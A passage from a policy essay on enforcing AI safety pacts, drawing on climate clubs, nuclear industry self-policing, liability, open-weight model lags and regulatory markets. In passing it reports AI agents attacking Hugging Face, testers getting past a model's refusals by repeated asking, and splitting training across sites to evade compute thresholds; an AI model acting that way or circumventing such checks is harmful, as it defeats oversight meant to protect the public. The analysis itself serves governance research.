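Without a tariff, no region joined, whatever the target carbon price. When Nordhaus started the model with the original industrialised members of the Kyoto Protocol and no penalties, the coalition collapsed every time. At medium tariffs, a target of $100 led to a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff rather than join, and a club with few members could not impose much of a penalty.

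His worked example for the United States shows where the incentive comes from. It assumes a target price of $25 and a club that already includes the other rich countries. Figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

The $44.1 billion advantage includes $36.7 billion that the United States gains by charging tariffs on the countries still outside. Most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, but a small tariff can benefit it by improving the terms on which it trades. The club deals with second-order free-riding this way, because members can gain from imposing the penalty. Nordhaus calls such a tariff an external penalty. It uses the trade relationship, so members don't have to punish a polluter by polluting more themselves.

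The result depends heavily on the assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. If retaliation cancelled the $36.7 billion gain, the United States would be only $7.4 billion better off joining than staying out, and slightly stronger retaliation would make staying out the better choice. Nordhaus wants international trade law amended to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. He also warns of a serious danger to the world trading system and calls his results an extended example rather than a specific treaty proposal.

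A club can also ask less of reluctant countries. Iverson (2024) adds a second tier, whose members must price carbon at a fixed fraction of the first tier's average or face tariffs. This gives the first tier an extra reason to raise its price, because the price required of the second tier rises too. In his model, the stable first tier consists of the United States and the European Union, and the world cuts emissions four and a half times as much as it would without coordination, which is still only a third of the efficient amount.

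The Montreal Protocol of 1987 applied a similar idea. From 1990 its members had to stop importing ozone-destroying chemicals from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting the chemicals to them. They later banned imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they obeyed the same limits were exempt, so the rules penalised countries more for their conduct than for refusing to sign. The treaty could take effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so outsiders faced closed markets from the start. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

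The trade rules were credible because members that enforced them also protected their own manufacturers from unregulated competition. But it also helped that chemical companies developed substitutes at a tolerable cost and that a fund paid for much of the change in poorer countries. With AI, the cost of restraint might look more like Nordhaus's $100 carbon price, which most regions refused to pay even under heavy tariffs.

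An AI club could follow the Montreal model more closely than the climate club, because frontier developers depend on a traded product. Members could refuse to supply advanced chips or large-scale cloud computing to any developer that rejected an agreed safety standard, and exempt non-members that met it. Developers would lose far more from this than from a tariff of a few per cent. But chip and cloud companies would lose sales each time they enforced the rule, so governments would probably have to require it or compensate them. Nordhaus's model leaves out catastrophic thresholds, which he expects would make coalitions less stable.

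### How nuclear operators policed one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by creating the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants. According to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs.

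INPO sends experienced operators, including some on loan from other utilities, to examine how a plant runs. Its presiding staff report their findings to the plant's senior managers and give the plant a numerical grade. The grade is confidential, but it affects the utility's standing with the chief executives of other utilities, whom INPO brings together at its conferences. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it also holds members to account through follow-up actions and insurance rates. The chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, told Camacho that INPO's process is far more intrusive than anything the NRC does.

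Utilities accepted this because they expected to suffer for one another's mistakes. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says they supported INPO because they recognised that any one utility's actions affect them all. Insurance also gave them a financial stake in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must contribute retrospective premiums, charged only after the accident. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, writes that this made the plants one another's insurers, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

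A pool like this gives members a reason to watch one another. Suppose ten AI developers share the cost of any accident equally and an accident costs 100, so that each pays 10. If one developer has a 20% chance of an accident instead of the usual 2%, it adds 1.8 to the expected costs of each of the other nine, so together they would gain by spending up to 16.2 to make it as safe as they are. But the careless developer pays only a tenth of the damage it causes, which weakens its incentive to be careful. A pool without inspections or higher premiums for riskier members could therefore make accidents more likely. Price-Anderson also caps the operators' total liability, so they do not bear the full cost of the worst accidents.

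American reactors ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). These figures measure reliability more directly than safety, and no comparable group of American plants went without INPO, so it is hard to tell how much INPO contributed. But unplanned shutdowns are expensive, so utilities could see that the inspectors' advice also saved them money.

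### How the chemical industry's scheme fell short

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's American trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and made participation a condition of membership. The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but it let companies set their own targets for reducing pollution. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the results, signed by its chief executive.

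The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by 2000. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used a federal register of toxic emissions to compare members with non-members from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

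A tonne of arsenic does much more harm than a tonne of alcohol, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount they would expect from a plant of that size making similar products. This produced three main findings:

- Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members.
- Members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. When the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, the gap was no longer statistically significant.
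- After 1990 non-members began to improve faster than before, while members carried on at about their old pace.

The evidence that membership made companies worse is therefore weak, but the study found no sign that it made them better. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a chemical company could point to real progress that its membership had not sped up. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully and done better on things the study did not measure, such as accidents.

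Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes two problems with such schemes: adverse selection, where poor performers join to improve their image, and moral hazard, where members relax after joining because nobody checks. Responsible Care also protected a different kind of commons from a fishery. Overfishing harms fishers directly, but pollution harmed chemical companies mainly by damaging their shared reputation, which a trade association can also defend with publicity.

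| | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every American utility with a nuclear plant | About a tenth of the chemical companies studied, including many of the largest |
| Who checked | Inspectors and staff from other plants | The company itself |
| After a poor result | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance and, in the worst cases, the regulator | Encouragement and offers of help |
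| Competition between members | Limited by government regulation | Ordinary commercial competition |
| Relation to lobbying | Separate from the industry's policy organisation | Run by the industry's lobby group |

Observers disagree about which difference mattered most. Claims Journal credits chief executives' involvement and private but highly critical peer review, and plays down penalties and federal authority. King and Lenox put more weight on the NRC, which the sociologist Joseph Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Both accounts could be right, since private criticism carries more weight when executives know the regulator could act, but comparing two industries isn't enough to show how much each feature contributed.

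Separating inspection from lobbying probably helped too. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling found that the American Petroleum Institute's role as the oil industry's chief lobbyist had compromised its work on safety standards. An industry representative told the commission that the standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every operator could easily meet.

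Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped bring about the improvement.

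INPO now has trouble recruiting. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme to start up new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Others told him that it was too early to commit or that they might join later. Newcomers have no operating plants to insure and have not seen inspections save them money. The NRC also plans to inspect plants less often, partly because it considers the industry's safety culture strong. If companies heed peer review because they fear the regulator, fewer inspections could weaken the safety culture the NRC is relying on.

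Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, but they compete much harder than regulated utilities do. They also have less evidence that one company's accident will ruin the rest. The Three Mile Island accident helped stop the American nuclear industry from expanding for decades, whereas OpenAI released Astra less than two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Which penalties reach AI developers now

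Private lawsuits can already cost AI companies a great deal. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled that a mother could pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her teenage son's suicide. The company and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and similar ones. From 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised product-liability rules expressly cover software, including AI. Under these rules, people injured by a defective product do not have to prove that its maker was negligent.

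These cases involve identifiable victims and a traceable product. Liability works less well when a criminal combines help from several models, or when a breach of safety rules has not yet hurt anyone. Outside audits could make liability more effective. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that auditors' findings would help courts distinguish recklessness from an accident. It also argues that courts might eventually treat the steps in the White House accord as the standard of care, even for companies that did not sign it.

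Insurance puts much less pressure on frontier developers than on nuclear plants. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability cover. An exclusion may make a business customer more cautious about using AI, but it doesn't lead insurers to inspect the developer. Specialist insurers sell cover against AI tools performing badly, which gives them a reason to test the tools first. A compulsory pool on the Price-Anderson model, in which frontier developers would pay for one another's disasters, is still only a proposal.

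Regulators can penalise some broken promises. California can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for each violation of Senate Bill 53, including failing to follow the safety framework that the developer published. If the chance of detection is 20%, the expected fine for one violation is at most $200,000. That expected fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain more by releasing a model early, although bad publicity and fines for further violations would add to the loss.

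The Federal Trade Commission can treat a false public promise as deception. It used this power against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer" and had to pay $193,000 under an order made final in February 2025. For a first deception, the commission often obtains only an order to stop, but it can seek large civil penalties if the company breaks that order. The Cato Institute notes that the commission could in principle act against signatories that break the White House accord, but that the accord does not cover companies that never signed. Such enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises more vaguely.

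Export controls were the most abrupt penalty of 2026. The Cato Institute says the government used them as a de facto market ban on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. But the threat of a ban encourages good behaviour only if companies know what would trigger it, and there was no agreed scale for rating jailbreaks when the government acted over Fable 5's. Procurement raises a similar problem, because a powerful customer can penalise a company for being too cautious as easily as for being careless. The Cato Institute cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military use of its models as an example of how officials can abuse broad discretion.

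Several of the other tools exist but are not yet used to enforce any shared safety rule. Governments restrict exports of advanced chips, but mainly based on where the buyer is and what it might do with them, not on whether it keeps its safety commitments. Cloud providers can close a customer's account under their own terms. A joint rule to cut off any developer that breaks a safety pact is still only a proposal. So are an AI club with trade penalties and an industry inspectorate that could send its worst findings to a regulator with the power to halt training.

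## What actors outside the arrangement can undo

Fines and supply bans work on companies that belong to a safety pact or depend on its members. They do little about an actor beyond the members' reach, such as a foreign developer with its own chips or a research group that has already published its model. Such an actor can do what the members agreed not to do, or catch up with them while they hold back.

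### When one optimist is enough

Even a careful, well-meaning outsider can undermine the arrangement. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers N actors who can each do something that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the result would be good for the world, but judges this with some random error. If the act is harmful and each actor has an independent probability p of thinking it good, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 5%, that chance is 23% for five actors and 64% for twenty.

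When any one of several actors can carry out an act alone, the most optimistic actor decides whether it happens, even if their errors in judging it cancel out on average. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. Mildly harmful acts are the most likely to be carried out by mistake. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the harm equals one standard deviation, each actor misjudges the act 16% of the time, and the chance that at least one of four actors does so is about 50%. Many people in nineteenth-century Australia, for example, could have released wild rabbits. In 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did so, expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

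Publishing a model's weights fits this pattern, since one publication is enough and nobody can recall the copies. As training gets cheaper, more developers can publish a model of a given strength. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly publishing one, and they make their mistakes independently, the risk rises from 23% with five developers to 64% with twenty, even though nobody has become less careful. If they all relied on the same flawed test, they would be right or wrong together, and the risk would stay at 5% however many there were. Commercial motives would raise the risk, because a company that profits from a release needs less convincing that the release is safe.

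The three remedies that Bostrom and colleagues suggest include sharing evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although the actors may still disagree, and sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share. Each actor can also correct its own judgement by asking how valuable the act would be if all the others had judged it harmful, because the actor's decision makes a difference only in that case. In one version of their model, where the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates that the act has any positive value. Each of two actors should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if its estimate is above 1.

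The last remedy is to defer to the group, through law, custom or a vote. If five actors each have a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful act, the chance that a majority does is about 0.1%. American microbiologists deferred to the group in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a 1975 conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines. But deferring to national law does not help with an international risk, because the country with the most favourable view of the act is the one most likely to allow it.

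*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that rational agents can allow for the unilateralist's curse, so people are wrong to treat it as a flaw in collective action for all kinds of agents. Rational agents can indeed allow for it, but they usually need to estimate how many others face the same choice, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do the calculation in practice.

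A more serious objection is that deference also blocks good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to them presumably thought he should not, so a vote among them would have stopped him. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that the historical record favours people like Ellsberg, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues do not claim it supports their principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies punished dissent so heavily that some extra unilateral action brought them closer to the right amount, and that a vote including the public might have favoured Ellsberg.

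The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any one of twenty actors can block a good act, and each has a 5% chance of misjudging it as harmful, the chance that somebody blocks it is 64%. A pact that needs every developer's signature has this weakness. A majority vote guards against both kinds of mistake, but a group can still release a useful model it wrongly delayed, while it cannot take back weights it wrongly published. The case for deference is therefore stronger for open-weight releases than for most of the acts Ellsberg's defenders have in mind.

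### How much time a lead can buy

Outsiders also limit what pacing can achieve. Suppose the members of a pact are L months ahead of the best outsider and slow down to a fraction f of full pace, while the outsider continues at full pace. After t months, the outsider has made t months of progress and the members have made ft months. The outsider draws level when t = L + ft, which gives t = L/(1 − f). By then the members have given up (1 − f)t = L months of progress, the same as their initial lead.

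If the members have a four-month lead and slow to half pace, the outsider catches up after eight months, by which time the slowdown has delayed the frontier by four months. The outsider catches up after four months if the members stop completely and after sixteen if they slow to three-quarters pace, but the delay is four months in both cases. A harsher slowdown uses up the lead sooner without lengthening the delay. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two to study existing models, which is far more than a four-month lead can provide on these assumptions.

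The least realistic assumption is that the outsider keeps the same pace whatever the members do. If the outsider moves at g times its old pace, it catches up after L/(g − f) months, where L is the members' lead in months and f is their pace as a fraction of their old pace. The delay by then is (1 − f) × L/(g − f) months. The table starts from a four-month lead with the members at half pace and changes one thing at a time.

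| What changes | Months until the outsider catches up | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 months |
| The outsider has less to copy and slows to three-quarters pace | 16 | 8 months |
| The outsider gains customers and staff and speeds up by a quarter | 5.3 | 2.7 months |
| Export controls have widened the lead to nine months | 18 | 9 months |
| Someone steals the members' best model for the outsider after two months | 2 | 1 month |

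Copying matters because a developer that learns mainly from the leaders has less to learn from when they slow down. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many people believe that Chinese laboratories made much of their progress this way, though several of them deny it. An outsider that only copied would slow down as much as the members and never catch up. If members with a four-month lead halved their pace, they could delay progress by a year before the outsider caught up only if the outsider slowed to two-thirds of its former pace.

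Leakage, the shift of restricted activity to actors or places the rules do not cover, has the opposite effect. Customers who want the newest model may move to an outsider, and investors and researchers may follow. The outsider then speeds up because the members slowed down. It keeps advancing at that higher speed after it takes the lead, which shortens the delay further.

Export controls can lengthen a lead, but slowly and unevenly. The United States has tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and the Chinese developer Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Tom's Hardware projects that these controls, combined with better defences against distillation, could put Chinese models up to nine months behind, but DeepSeek is already trying to replace American chips with Huawei's. Trade measures could also persuade some outsiders to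 join the pact, which would solve the problem more directly.

Theft of the weights could end the lead at once. If it happened two months into a half-pace slowdown, the members would have gained only one month of delay. This is the worst case, because a thief would still need chips and skilled staff to continue at full pace. Even so, pacing depends on protecting the weights, and when researchers scored the 2023 White House commitments, they found public evidence of that protection less often than evidence of anything else.

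### How far behind the outsiders are

Most published estimates of the lead compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. The comparison is useful because many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, although American companies publish weights too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. For cyberattacks there are tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

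| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model and best closed model | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open-weight models and leading closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best open-weight model and best closed model | 93 days |
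| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Best American open-weight model and best closed model | 177 days |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag uses a generous test. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled comparisons. If it must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch AI also says the true gap may be larger, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers aim more directly at the public ones, and closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, another LessWrong post, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers often use outside companies to host the Chinese models, and poor hosting could make those models look weaker than they are.

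The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Anthropic released a model with the same score. By 3 December no stronger open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A pact that started just after a strong open-weight release would have less time than one that started just before.

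AISI gave each model 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. In one attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025, so outsiders seem to have been catching up in cybersecurity.

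AISI notes that it used only a few test networks, which lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It also did not try to get the most out of the open-weight models, so they may be slightly better than they appeared. The comparison came too early to show whether open-weight developers can match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

A separate test, published on 23 July 2026, suggested that they had not matched it yet. The British and American governments' testing institutes examined Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark in which models must turn a known flaw into a working attack. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports an overall score of 32.2% for Kimi K3, against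 an average of 76.2% for leading American models. Although a gap in percentage points can't be converted into months, the same model was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index at its release, so a model with a small general lag can be much further behind in a particular dangerous skill.

These figures for L hold only if every American frontier developer joins the pact. Meta's chief executive saw little need for a joint slowdown. On Epoch AI's index, the model Meta released in April 2026 scored almost the same as one Anthropic had released two months earlier, though the margins of error are wide. If Meta stayed out, the lead might be closer to two months than to four.

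### Rules that depend on a few visible developers

Many of the rules in earlier sections assume that, after release, a developer can still watch for misuse, ban a customer, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up all of these options. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people with the weights can often reverse that training. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without reversing it, by asking again a few times. At list prices, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

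Open projects can set rules for their own contributors, but these rules do not bind outsiders who download a copy of the model. Once the weights are public, the remaining controls apply to whoever hosts the model and supplies the hardware. An if-then commitment for an open-weight model therefore has to take effect before publication.

Rules that apply only above a threshold of training computation also have a gap, because they can miss models nearly as capable as those they cover. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and, more speculatively, that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later, with roughly a tenth as many operations. A rule with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have covered GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5.

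Regulators favour computing power as a target because they can detect it, measure it and deny it to people, and because few companies supply it. Inspectors can find a huge data centre far more easily than an algorithm. Spreading training over many sites weakens this advantage. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) proposes separate terms for two developments. In distributed training, a developer combines several data centres, as Google and OpenAI have done for frontier models. Decentralised training pools computing power from many places over slower connections, and some start-ups have been working on it since about 2024.

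Both make it easier to stay below a threshold by splitting up the work, much as a money launderer divides a large deposit into small ones. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips needed about 29 days for a run of 10²⁶ operations. If a developer puts 10,000 of them at each of ten sites and loses a fifth of their speed to slow connections, the run takes about 36 days. A rule that inspects only sites with more than 20,000 chips would miss it. Regulators could respond by counting all the chips a company owns, wherever they are. This count would not work for a network of thousands of separate owners, which would also be hard to shut down because the other machines could carry on when one owner withdrew.

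So far, decentralised training has been much too small to threaten a pact between frontier developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, while Kimi K3.1 Pro is in the class of models with about 3 trillion, some 300 times as many. But the methods are improving. The same paper cites research that cuts the bandwidth needed between machines by a factor of 100, which makes limits on networking equipment less useful. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) aims to divide training into pieces that suit consumer hardware, so that networks of small actors can build capable models.

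Present frontier models still need large numbers of scarce chips, so Mueller, the strongest sceptic cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, goes too far in arguing that AI computing is just distributed computing and that governing it would require total control over all such infrastructure. But the paper also warns that frontier training could become less visible within a decade if spread-out training keeps growing. A pact that relies on inspecting data centres may therefore have a limited life, and its members would do well to develop other checks while inspection still works.

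### What openness gives defenders and critics

Openness also has safety benefits that a pact could destroy. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot argues that open-weight models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that receive little attention. A hospital can run such a model on its own machines without sending confidential data to a supplier, and the supplier cannot change or withdraw it. Moonshot has a commercial interest in this argument, but AISI, which does not sell models, lists similar benefits. The argument is stronger because closed developers' restrictions, such as OpenAI's limits on Astra, also block some legitimate defensive work.

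Outside researchers also benefit from open-weight models. Evaluators given access by Anthropic and OpenAI depend on the companies for that access and often for permission to publish. Anyone can study an open-weight model without asking, and some safety research, including part of AISI's, requires the weights. If a pact made open release impossible, public knowledge about how advanced models behave would depend even more on the companies that the pact is supposed to restrain.

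Attackers get the same access as defenders, so much depends on who can use it faster. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. A slowdown by the leaders does not lengthen this period for abilities that already exist. If outsiders are four months behind and keep their pace, they reach today's frontier in four months whether or not the leaders pause. A company that needs six months to repair its systems would be exposed for two months. The slowdown delays only abilities nobody has yet, unless the outsiders depend on copying the leaders.

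Publishing a model with some abilities removed is a possible compromise. Moonshot says it removed data related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro because it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". On the company's own test the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. Nobody has independently verified these results, the model still beat its predecessor, and a skilled user could try to train the missing ability back in. Still, an outsider chose to limit its own model and accepted some loss of performance. In the same month China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that find software flaws, citing the danger to critical infrastructure. Both steps came from actors outside the American companies' pacing plans, and both concern cyberattacks,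 which threaten an outsider's own country as much as any other.

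## Private regulators and industry standards bodies

Someone has to turn a safety pact's general promises into detailed rules and revise those rules as models change. Government agencies often lack the specialists to do this quickly, and developers that write their own rules have an incentive to make them lenient. A regulatory market is meant to avoid both problems by having the government set the required outcome and license competing private regulators to make sure developers achieve it. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its own members, with or without government supervision. In September 2026, California passed two laws that use parts of the regulatory market model, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a self-regulatory organisation.

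### How a regulatory market works

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) as a way to attract private money and talent to regulation. Suppose a government wants to limit the harm done by AI programs that advise patients. The market would work in five steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, for example that a program may give dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 10,000.
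2. It licenses private regulators that show they can hold developers to that outcome.
3. Every developer that wants to offer such a program must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulator decides how its clients should reach the outcome, tests their programs and penalises those that fall short.
5. The government checks the results and revokes the licence of any regulator whose clients keep missing the target.

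A regulatory market differs from self-regulation because the government, rather than the companies, decides how safe is safe enough. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) treats the regulatory market as a structure that could include other market-based tools for measuring or pricing AI risk.

Private regulators have a reason to invent cheaper and more accurate tests, because these would attract developers as customers. But a developer may also prefer a regulator that overlooks problems. Competition therefore improves oversight only if the government can tell a good regulator from a lenient one.

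This is feasible for the medical program. If inspectors check 30,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no dangerous advice, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. The same approach would not work for catastrophes, because a government that tolerated a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year would need about 30,000 years without one to reach the same confidence. It would have to set a substitute target, such as a maximum score on a hacking test, and would then face the same disputes over measurement that arise with the companies' own thresholds. Hadfield and Clark accept in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that the scheme will not work in all circumstances.

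### Paying regulators to be vigilant

A government might have to pay private regulators to do their job well, since good inspectors and tests are expensive. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models two ways of paying them. The model has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, which learn by copying more successful peers. Each regulator chooses either to invest in good oversight or to provide poor oversight that detects nothing, and the companies see this choice before they act. A company can always be careful, always rush, or be careful only when its regulator is good.

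In the main example, rushing makes a company 1.5 times as fast but brings a 60% risk of disaster. A good regulator catches 60% of the companies that rush. The prize for reaching the market first is worth 100 per unit of development time, and precautions cost 1.

Under a poor regulator, a company that rushes against a careful rival has an expected payoff of 100 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 60. Being careful would give it only 49, because it would win half the time and pay for precautions. Under a good regulator, a company that rushes escapes detection 40% of the time, which contributes 0.4 × 60 = 24. The other 60% of the time, the regulator catches it and slows it to half the careful speed. It then has a one in three chance of winning, which contributes 0.6 × 1/3 × 100 = 20. Rushing is now worth 44, less than the 49 from being careful.

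Under a bounty, the government pays the regulator 1.2 for catching unsafe behaviour. Under vigilance pay, it pays 1.2 upfront but takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour that it should have detected. Good oversight costs the regulator 1 more than poor oversight. The table applies the model's formulas to these figures to show whether the regulator gains from good oversight.

| What companies do | Bounty: good / poor regulator | Vigilance pay: good / poor regulator |
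|---|---|---|
| Always careful | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always rush | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Careful only under a good regulator | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

The bottom row matters most, because companies adapt to the oversight they face. A good regulator that relies on bounties deters its clients from rushing, so it catches nobody and earns nothing for its effort, however large the bounty. Vigilance pay rewards the regulator for the deterrence itself, and it works in this case as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of good oversight.

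Bounties might also lead a regulator to exaggerate or invent violations, especially when its clients are careful. They would make the regulator an adversary of the companies, which employ many advocates of AI safety. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can act as a hidden bounty. If customers ranked AI evaluators by how many flaws they found, an evaluator whose clients had become safer would fall in the ranking.

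Even with vigilance pay, regulators become complacent when companies are careful whatever happens, because a poor regulator then keeps the full 1.2 and a good one keeps only 0.2. Some companies then start to rush again. In the simulations, many regulators, though not all, became good where oversight could deter rushing.

When companies rush no matter what, good regulators lose money and give up. Bova and colleagues see this as partly an advantage. In their basic model, if rushing makes a company 1.5 times as fast, society does better with careful companies only when the risk of disaster is above 33%, since 1.5 × (1 − 1/3) = 1. If rushing makes a company four times as fast, the threshold is 75%. Below the threshold, strict oversight slows useful work. A government regulator that always provided good oversight would deter more of the dangerous behaviour than the market would, but it would also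 punish much more risk-taking that society would prefer to allow.

But that comparison assumes that the government regulator is as good at detection as the private ones. The market does better because its regulators sometimes give up, so the result does not support Hadfield and Clark's argument that a market would attract more talent. The regulators may also give up in the wrong cases. The basic model leaves out harm to people outside the AI companies. When Bova and colleagues add that harm, more caution is better for society, but neither the companies nor the regulators change their behaviour unless the government changes the incentives. Governments could then justify larger payments. With the figures above, the payment would have to exceed about 2.8 to keep regulators good when every company rushes.

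The government can take the money back only if it finds out what a regulator missed, which the model assumes it always does. If it discovered only one missed violation in five, the payment would have to exceed 5 instead of 1 to make good oversight worthwhile. A regulatory market therefore still needs a government with its own experts and access to AI systems. Leniency could also be profitable, because Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably. If a poor regulator could charge 3 extra, the payment would have to exceed 4 even with perfect government monitoring. Bova and colleagues leave collusion and capture for later research, although the main fear about such schemes is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees.

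### What California enacted

The original version of California's Senate Bill 813, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), proposed something close to a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models for renewable periods of three years. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

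Neither feature is in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the job to the state's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It must also develop procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example because of a conflict of interest, a false statement or poor cybersecurity.

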